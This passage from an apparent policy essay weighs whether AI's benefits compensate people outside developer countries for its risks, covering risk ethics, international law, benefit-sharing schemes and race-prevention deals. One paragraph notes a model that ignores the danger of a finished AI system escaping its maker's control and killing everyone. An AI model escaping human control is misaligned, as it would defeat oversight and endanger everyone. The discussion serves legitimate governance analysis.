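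Hansson's solution is to look at exchanges of risk. For example, you and I each accept some danger from the other's driving. The risks can also differ in kind. People who live near one factory may use the products of a second, whose neighbours use the products of the first. On this view, a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

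Hansson then adds a fairness requirement. He imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class lives in safety and comfort. Everyone benefits from this system, but it is plainly unfair. The final version of his test therefore requires the system to be *equitable*. It also requires anyone who imposes a risk to justify exposing a particular person to it, such as a nurse in Malawi, rather than just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

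It's hard to say which system AI belongs to. Outsiders also create risks for Americans. Norway sells oil and gas whose emissions warm the whole planet, and a new virus could emerge on a farm in almost any country. Outsiders have also gained from earlier American inventions. A defender of the offset could treat AI as one part of this larger exchange, and Hansson's rule seems to allow that. But a large enough system can excuse nearly anything, because the United States could point to its past vaccines whenever it wanted to take a new risk. Hansson accepts that his preliminary proposal needs more detail. A sensible addition would require each major new risk to leave the people exposed to it better off than they would be under a safer alternative that was actually available.

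AI probably passes the weaker version of the test for the average outsider, but fails the fairness requirement. In the earlier example, where benefits arrive late and are used less heavily, the average outsider still came out slightly ahead, but the average American's net gain was about eleven times as large. This inequality is uncomfortably close to the one between Hansson's two classes. The test also applies to individuals, so a gain for the average outsider doesn't justify the risk to a worker in Manila who loses her job to AI and can't afford the new medicines.

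Passing the test would require benefits that arrive at about the same time as the risk, and help for people whom AI makes worse off. Hansson says in a note that the right not to face a risk is overridden, not cancelled. It seems to follow that a developer country whose AI passed the test would still have to keep reducing the risk and be honest with other countries about how large it is.

### When the harm would kill the recipient

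Nobody can compensate a dead person. A government could pay the families of people who died in a pandemic, but after an extinction there would be no families and no government. Any compensation for the risk of death has to come beforehand, much as a company pays oil rig workers extra for dangerous work. Unlike those workers, people exposed to AI risk from another country cannot turn it down.

The size of the advance payment can be estimated by valuing a year of life as in Jones's model. For someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American, making up for a one-off 1% chance of death would require raising their consumption by about 4% for the rest of their life. A 5% chance would require an increase of about 21%, and a 10% chance about 51%. The required increase grows faster than the risk, and no amount would make up for certain death.

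A 2% rise in income, the figure assumed earlier for countries outside the advanced economies, would compensate for only about a 0.5% chance of death. Medicines could compensate for much more, because someone who expects to gain twenty healthy years has good reason to accept a larger risk.

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of the 24 risks they considered, and above 10% for five of them, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe need not kill everyone, so any one person's chance of dying would be lower. The estimates matched those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. Modest economic gains could make up for a chance of death of a few tenths of 1%, but if the chance is several per cent, most outsiders would need far larger gains than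 they have received so far.

These figures leave out part of the loss. A parent who would accept a 1% risk to her own life in return for a higher income might refuse the same risk to her children. Extinction would also end her language, her country and everything she hoped to leave behind.

### A benefit that people have a claim to anyway

In July 2026 the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world. They contrasted two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that forceps might have made safer. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt, and Volvo let every other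 manufacturer use the design for free.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from such inventions, which means more than having an opportunity to do so. They give five grounds:

- **Human rights.** People have a right to essentials such as health care and education, and technology is often the best practical way to provide them. This claim runs out once people's basic needs are met.
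- **Beneficence.** Developers who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Critics can reply that building AI is very expensive, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the cost is small next to the possible gains.
- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. That is unfair, and sharing technology could make it less so. Some philosophers agree that it is unfair but deny that anyone therefore has a duty to fix it.
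- **Shared knowledge.** AI companies build on centuries of mathematics and science, and on data, minerals and labour from around the world. The people who contributed should get something back. It is less clear that literally everyone contributed.
- **Economic institutions.** Trade and property rules favour rich countries, and those who profit from an unfair system should help to correct it.

None of the five establishes how much each person should get. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and that ordinary sales can satisfy the claim if prices don't exclude people. They reject only an exclusive right to the benefits.

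If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that developers already owe people the benefits of AI, it seems that those benefits can't also compensate for the risk. If I owe you £100 and then break your window, paying you £100 doesn't cover both the debt and the damage. This conclusion is inferred from their argument, and they don't draw it themselves. They do mention, without developing the point, that exposure to risk is a further reason developers might owe people something, which suggests a separate obligation on top of the others.

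Suppose an outsider has a claim to 10 units of benefit, receives 12, and bears a risk that lowers her welfare by 5. She is 7 units better off than she would be with no AI, so the benefits offset the risk in the welfare sense. But she already had a claim to 10 of the 12 units, so only 2 can compensate her for the risk, and the developer country still owes her 3.

This inference is stronger on some of the five grounds than on others. It works best for shared knowledge and unfair institutions, where the benefit repays something that people contributed or lost. It works less well for human rights, because any benefit beyond basic needs could still count as compensation. It fails on the simplest version of beneficence, because someone who only wants to produce the best overall result subtracts the risk from the benefit instead of treating the two separately.

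One counterexample is a patient who is entitled to an operation at a public hospital. The operation carries some risk, but nobody thinks the hospital must pay her extra for bearing it, because the benefit she is owed also justifies the risk. Similarly, if outsiders are owed a cure that only advanced AI can find, the cure can justify any unavoidable risk in finding it.

But the patient consents, and the surgeon has to take reasonable care. If the surgeon rushes to finish before a colleague, the patient's right to the operation doesn't excuse the rushing. So a benefit that people are owed can justify the risk needed to produce it, but not the extra risk that comes from racing a competitor or skipping tests. Since much of the worry about AI concerns that extra risk, the inference still mostly holds.

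### Whose advantages the law counts

Article 10 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) lists what governments should consider when a lawful activity in one country could cause significant harm in another. One factor is how the activity's social, economic and technical advantages "for the State of origin" compare with the potential harm to the other state.

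The advantages named there are those of the developer country. On a literal reading, larger profits in California would strengthen the American case for exposing Ghana to a risk, even if Ghana got nothing. This is nearly the reverse of the offset claim. The International Law Commission took this weighing of advantages against harm partly from a German court, which in 1927 compared one state's gain with another's injury in a dispute over the Danube's waters.

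However, the list in Article 10 is open-ended and gives no factor a fixed weight. The United States could point to what Ghana gains from AI, and Ghana could reply that its share is small. Some of the listed factors would help Ghana, such as whether the developer could get comparable results from a less dangerous activity, which might include specialised medical AI. Governments should also consider the standards that the affected country applies to similar activities, which would hurt Ghana's case if it had no AI safety rules of its own.

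Under the articles, the country where the activity takes place must warn the countries that could be affected, share what it knows about the risk and consult them in good faith. Those countries have up to six months to respond, but they cannot veto the activity. If the talks fail, the first country may go ahead, although it must still take the others' interests into account. Some governments worried that this balancing of interests would weaken the basic duty to take care. The International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject replied that the balancing only defined the duty in a way both sides could accept.

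The articles may not cover AI. They apply to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", which might include a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory but probably not the loss of export jobs. A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a pathogen would be a harder case, because the physical harm would come from the terrorist's actions and not directly from the AI company's.

The articles aren't a treaty either. According to Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023), the UN General Assembly only took note of them. As of July 2015, the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no UN treaty based on them. The general duty to prevent environmental harm across borders has firmer support, because the International Court of Justice has recognised it as part of international law.

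An earlier International Law Commission draft included the principle that a victim of harm from a lawful activity shouldn't have to bear the entire loss. In 2001 the Commission stressed prevention instead, because compensation often can't restore what people had before. That reasoning is even stronger when the harm could be a global catastrophe.

### The comparison with climate change

The dispute over who should pay for climate change raises the same question about harm that has already happened. Industrial countries produced most past emissions, but they also produced vaccines, fertilisers and mobile phones that people in poor countries use. Some people argue that these benefits should reduce what industrial countries owe.

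Floods that climate change probably made worse killed more than 1,700 people in Pakistan in 2022. Two years later, Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, which were cheap largely because German electricity customers had subsidised the early market and Chinese factories had then expanded production. Pakistanis gained a great deal from the panels, but the panels don't compensate a family that lost its home in the floods, and Pakistan still had to buy them.

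Governments generally haven't treated shared technology as a credit against damage from emissions. In the 1992 UN climate convention, rich countries promised to help poorer countries pay for climate measures and obtain clean technology. Sharing technology was therefore an obligation, which supports the idea that a benefit already owed can't also compensate for something else. Rich countries have avoided liability in other ways. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they agreed that its article on climate losses provides no basis for liability or compensation. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a country that breaches its climate obligations may nevertheless owe compensation if the injured country can show that the breach caused the damage.

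The comparison with carbon emissions is inexact because scientists can measure past emissions and estimate the damage, whereas an AI catastrophe might never happen. This makes it harder to say what an AI developer owes. But the engineers who built the first coal-fired power stations didn't know that they were changing the climate. The heads of AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could be catastrophic, so they can't claim ignorance. They can also still prevent the harm, which past emitters cannot.

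### What people outside the developer countries ask for

Governments in poorer countries have mostly asked for more AI. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya, signed a statement at a summit in Paris that made wider access to AI one of its first priorities, though the United States didn't sign. Two months later, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for computing power, skills and AI companies on the continent. In July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for the United Nations to lead AI governance and for poorer countries to have a fair part in it. India made access a main theme of the summit it hosted in February 2026. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global AI fund.

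Governments' requests for a share of AI's benefits give some support to the argument that those benefits offset the risk, since governments that feared AI more than they wanted it would be unlikely to ask so often. But a country can want the chatbots and medicines that exist today without agreeing to the risks of the next model. Declining the benefits wouldn't protect it from those risks, so asking for a share is reasonable however serious it thinks they are.

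Another reason governments in the global South say less about catastrophe, Abungu and colleagues suggest, is that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of their attention and money. The paper, most of whose contributors are connected with African research programmes, argues that these countries should nevertheless try to influence how companies develop highly capable AI, partly because such AI could strengthen authoritarian governments and make people easier to manipulate.

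Public opinion on AI varies widely between countries. In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 16% were more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 57% of people in emerging economies (including China) were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Yet 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation.

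People had much less confidence in the countries developing AI. In Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. These surveys asked about AI in general, not what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for better medicines or a higher income.

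## Agreements to share AI's benefits

Sharing the benefits of AI could remove a developer country's bias towards risk, but only if the country gives away more as it gains more. Estimates from earlier technologies suggest that the United States would have to give away a third to a half of its gains from AI. By late 2026 no government had promised anything close to that. A deal between the leading country and its nearest rival looks more achievable because each has something the other wants, though other countries might gain little from it.

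### Fixed payments and shares of the gain

In an earlier example, the developer country got 30% of the world's benefit and bore 10% of its expected loss. It stopped at a development level of 7.5, although 5 would have been best for the world. Now suppose it agrees to pay outsiders a fixed sum of 5. The payment makes them better off, but the developer country owes the same amount wherever it stops, so each further step is worth as much to it as before and it still goes to 7.5.

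If it instead hands over two thirds of its benefit, each further step brings it a third as much benefit but the same danger as before. Its share of the benefit, *b*, falls to 10%, equal to its share of the loss, *r*, and it stops at 5.

| Agreement | Level of development | Developer country's net | Outsiders' net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| Fixed payment of 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
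| Two thirds of the developer country's benefit | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Two thirds of its benefit, and outsiders pay it a fixed 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A self-interested country would refuse to give away two thirds of its benefit for nothing, because that would leave it with 2.5 instead of 11.25. It would agree if outsiders paid it 10, and both sides would then be better off than with no agreement. Outsiders could offer something other than money, since it would be strange for Malawi to pay the United States to be careful. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States wants other countries to help enforce its export controls and support its approach to AI governance.

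History suggests that the United States gets about 8% of the benefit and bears about 4% of the loss, so it would have to give other countries half of its gains. About 37% would be enough if each dollar did ten times as much good abroad as at home because the recipients are poorer. If AI raised American incomes by 10%, half of that gain would be about 4.5% of national income. That is far more than the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7%, which only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded in 2023.

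Free access to AI makes more development worth its risk to the world, but it doesn't slow the United States down, because Americans give up little when people abroad use the same software. In the example where benefits arrived ten years late and people abroad used them 53% as intensively as Americans did, the United States stopped development at level 5, while the best level for the world was 2.9. If people abroad used AI as intensively as Americans, the best level would rise to 4.3, closing about two thirds of the gap.

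A company that cares only about profit will behave the same way whether its shareholders keep all of the profit or half of it, because the same plan is most profitable in both cases. Giving half away makes the company more careful only if the people in charge weigh its profits against their own chance of dying in a catastrophe.

### Chips, access or cash

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms, which differ in how they affect the offset.

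| Form of sharing | Developer country's share of the benefit | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Falls if local companies succeed | Often years, to train people and build data centres | Rises, with more developers and more chances for misuse |
| Access to AI systems | Falls as outsiders use AI more | Short for people who are already online | Rises with powerful models, especially open-weight ones |
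| Money | Falls if payments grow with the gains from AI | Short once there are profits to share | Hardly changes |

The resources that countries could share include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could buy chips together, much as European countries pool money for the CERN physics laboratory, and let researchers in poorer countries use them. Donors could also pay for cloud computing, which is easier to adjust or withdraw than chips. But chips are of little use without engineers, who often emigrate. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, so a training scheme could end up helping companies abroad.

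Donors could widen access by subsidising AI as they do vaccines. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, though customers in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues knew of no leading developer that charged less in poorer countries. That August, OpenAI began selling a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.60, and in November it made the plan free there for a year.

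Money is the most flexible form of benefit sharing, because a country that needs nurses more than chatbots can hire nurses. But payments to governments may never reach the intended recipients, and payments to individuals let foreigners decide how to distribute a large sum within another country.

### Five difficulties

Agreements to share AI's benefits may be unnecessary if AI spreads without them. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times by early 2025, and OpenAI offered its cheap ChatGPT plan in India to gain customers. But businesses that build on AI pay for each use. In early 2025, moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of average income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling, so the argument that agreements are unnecessary is fairly strong for chatbots.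 It is much weaker for electricity, phones and clinics, which AI companies don't provide.

An international body set up to spread AI would also have to help build schools, infrastructure and local businesses. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) expresses doubt that such a body would be an effective way to promote development.

Sharing may also be politically intractable. Voters rarely reward a government for sending money abroad, and usually no court can make a country keep its promise. The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025. Dennis and colleagues reply that donors can start with cheap, low-risk projects that also serve their own interests, such as internet cables or loans to buy American technology. This is sensible, but self-interest has led to little sharing so far. The US export bank approved less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI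 between January 2020 and September 2023.

Sharing can also add to the risk it is meant to offset. The more people who can use a powerful model, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to make a weapon, and having more companies at the frontier may increase the pressure to skip tests. Dennis and colleagues accept that the extra harm could outweigh the benefits. Developers can reduce the harm by keeping a model on their own servers and limiting what users can do with it, and cloud companies can check that nobody uses donated computing power to train a dangerous system. Specialised tools for farming or medicine mostly avoid these risks.

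Rivalry limits sharing too, because governments will be least willing to share AI when it gives them the most power. But they also share to win allies and customers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative offers poorer countries infrastructure and AI services, and in 2024 the United States announced a $100 million partnership for training and access. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing on American terms could concentrate power further without giving poorer countries much capacity of their own.

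That dependence could lead to coercion. A country that runs its hospitals on donated AI would find it hard to refuse the donor's demands. A developer country could also restrict exports it would otherwise have allowed, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, recommends binding rights of access, contracts that guarantee continued service, and jointly governed infrastructure. Open-weight models offer stronger protection, since developers can't recall them.

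Measures that prevent misuse can make coercion easier. A developer that can cut off a terrorist's access to a model can also cut off a government over its votes at the UN. A model that can't be withdrawn protects a clinic in Accra from losing access, but it also lets terrorists keep using it. Sharing cash instead largely avoids this dilemma, although donors can stop paying.

### The Oxford framework

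Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to balance access and safety by including safety in their definition of benefit-sharing. Their framework, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in December 2025, has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also describe what poorer countries need before they can benefit.

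Some of the practical ideas came from a workshop in Oxford that September. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) sets out what India could do with them at the summit it was about to host. The initiative wanted a public system for AI, similar to India's digital payments system, which any bank or app can connect to. The AI system would offer free models and data in many languages. Indian supercomputers could host the first hub, and partner countries could receive computing credits. The initiative also proposed shared licensing of patents, which has made some medicines cheaper, and a review, led by experts from poorer countries, of the good and harm AI does there.

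Most of these ideas involve modest models for health, farming and schools, so they would add little risk. They would mainly increase how intensively people use AI, which mattered more in the earlier calculations than the delay did. But they would take almost nothing from the countries developing AI, so they wouldn't slow its development. Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities also requires someone to decide which ones are dangerous. If only the United States and China decide, other countries may suspect them of protecting their lead.

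### Pledging profits before they exist

Under a Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company signs a contract to share its profits if they become enormous. In one illustration, the company would owe nothing on yearly profit up to 0.1% of world output, which is now well over $100 billion. It would owe 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profit above 10%.

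A company that doubts it will ever earn so much expects to give up little by signing early. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to keep such a promise if it is legally binding from the start, because directors may later have a duty to put shareholders first.

A pledge matters more when AI's owners keep more of its value. In the earlier example, Americans received 27% of the benefit, measured in money, when owners kept 2.2% of the surplus, and 53% when owners kept half. If American owners gave half of their profits to outsiders, the 27% would fall only to 26%, but the 53% would fall to 33%. A pledge therefore works like insurance, because it does little if competition keeps AI cheap but a lot if a few companies end up with much of the world's income.

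OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns. Any profit above the cap was to go to the company's nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and protection against AI's risks. The value of its stake rises with the company's value, as a windfall payment would, but the stake doesn't guarantee outsiders any particular share.

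Under another proposal, the AI growth bond, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. Outsiders would pay a fixed price now for an income that grows with AI, similar to the arrangement in the last row of the table of agreements. The obstacle is the price of the shares, since Nvidia alone was worth more than $4 trillion in late 2025.

### Promises and deliveries by late 2026

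The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 ended with the New Delhi Declaration. The Oxford initiative had wanted signatories to commit to open-weight models and more representative data. The declaration instead takes note of a "voluntary and non-binding" Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. It has 91 supporters, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* includes both the United States and China among them. It is easier to get both countries to sign a declaration when it doesn't require either of them to pay.

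In New Delhi, leading AI companies also signed two voluntary commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as safety commitments. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies that aims to counter China's AI efforts. A large country with something to offer may get chips faster by joining an alliance than by asking everyone to share.

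UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for $3 billion to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. That is less than 50 cents per person there. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish the "proposed Global Fund on AI". It was addressing the first session of the UN's new forum on AI governance, in Geneva.

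The forum had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments put building capacity first, while most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first. The co-chairs' summary, published on 8 September, records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but it can't commit anyone to pay. Governments will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the next co-chairs will work towards a common understanding of priorities.

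Individual programmes have attracted some money. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced about $100 million for AI in Africa. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 followed in 2024 with a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, or about $50,000 per clinic. These programmes could do a lot of good locally, but they are tiny compared with half of America's gains from AI. Most of the benefits outsiders have received so far have come from free chatbots, open-weight models and projects such as India's monsoon forecasts, not from international agreements to share.

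### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

A leading country may have a more selfish reason to share: to keep a rival out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that can each pay for AI research in every period. Research may produce a useful discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be the one that leads to transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage and leaves the other worse off. Neither state knows how many discoveries that will take.

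In the deal studied, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leading state discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on.

Two states can both gain from an agreement in which only one does AI research and shares the results with the other. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Because only one state is experimenting, there are on average half as many accidents per period as when both do research.

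The deal often works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the follower has to be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. When ordinary discoveries are very valuable, no gap works, because both states want to keep doing research whatever the other does. When they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

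Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the deal failed at every gap, because the leader no longer had enough to fear from a race.

Sharing discoveries can keep a follower out of an AI race in some cases where cash can't. If the leader only pays the follower to stay out, the leader's advantage grows until the follower is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to pay. The follower can see this coming, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. In other cases, cash works and sharing discoveries doesn't. Some deals hold even if the leader can't detect secret research, for example when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

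In the model, accidents come from the research that leads to transformative AI, and the finished system never escapes its maker's control. This leaves out the danger that worries many people most. A deal could therefore put the leader under less pressure and still end in a system that kills everyone. Stafford and Trager expect a deal to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but they don't model safety spending.

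Another way to prevent a race is to share the prize for winning it. If the winner gives 30% of the prize to outsiders, it still ends up ahead of the loser by 70% of the prize. If it gives the 30% to the loser, the gap falls to 40%, and an equal split removes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that with an equal split, each side can decide when to launch based on whether its system is safe. Payments to an outsider such as Ghana would thus do only half as much to slow a race between Washington and Beijing as payments of the same size from the winner to the loser.

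*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. In its model of three labs, removing the commercial prize for being ahead closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and coordinating. Publishing every finding to every lab at once would also align their incentives, but it would give would-be misusers access too.

A country like Malawi can't threaten to win the AI race, so a leader has little reason to offer it benefits for staying out. The exception in Stafford and Trager's model is a country that is far behind but whose own experiments could cause accidents that do serious harm abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar bargain, modelled on the UN biodiversity treaty, under which poorer countries can get a share of benefits in return for their genetic resources or for biosafety.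 Criminals could misuse AI from almost anywhere, so rich countries might offer benefits to governments that help stop them.

### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build a bomb. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they comply and shares knowledge about running reactors safely.

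The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments objected that it would permanently divide the world into countries with the bomb and countries without it. Several of these governments could have built a bomb within about ten years, so the superpowers had a strong reason to listen. They added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

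Some historians doubt that the treaty was an exchange, since the United States also helped countries that hadn't joined. There is also evidence that civilian nuclear help made some countries more likely to seek weapons. But one of the studies that found this also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Other research suggests that the prospect of getting nuclear technology persuaded some countries to join.

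An AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can measure uranium, but a stolen model fits on a few hard drives, and building a medical AI takes much the same skills as building a dangerous one. Dennis and colleagues also note that the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has caused growing resentment. The treaty commits the five original nuclear powers to work towards giving up their weapons but sets no deadline, and all five still have them.
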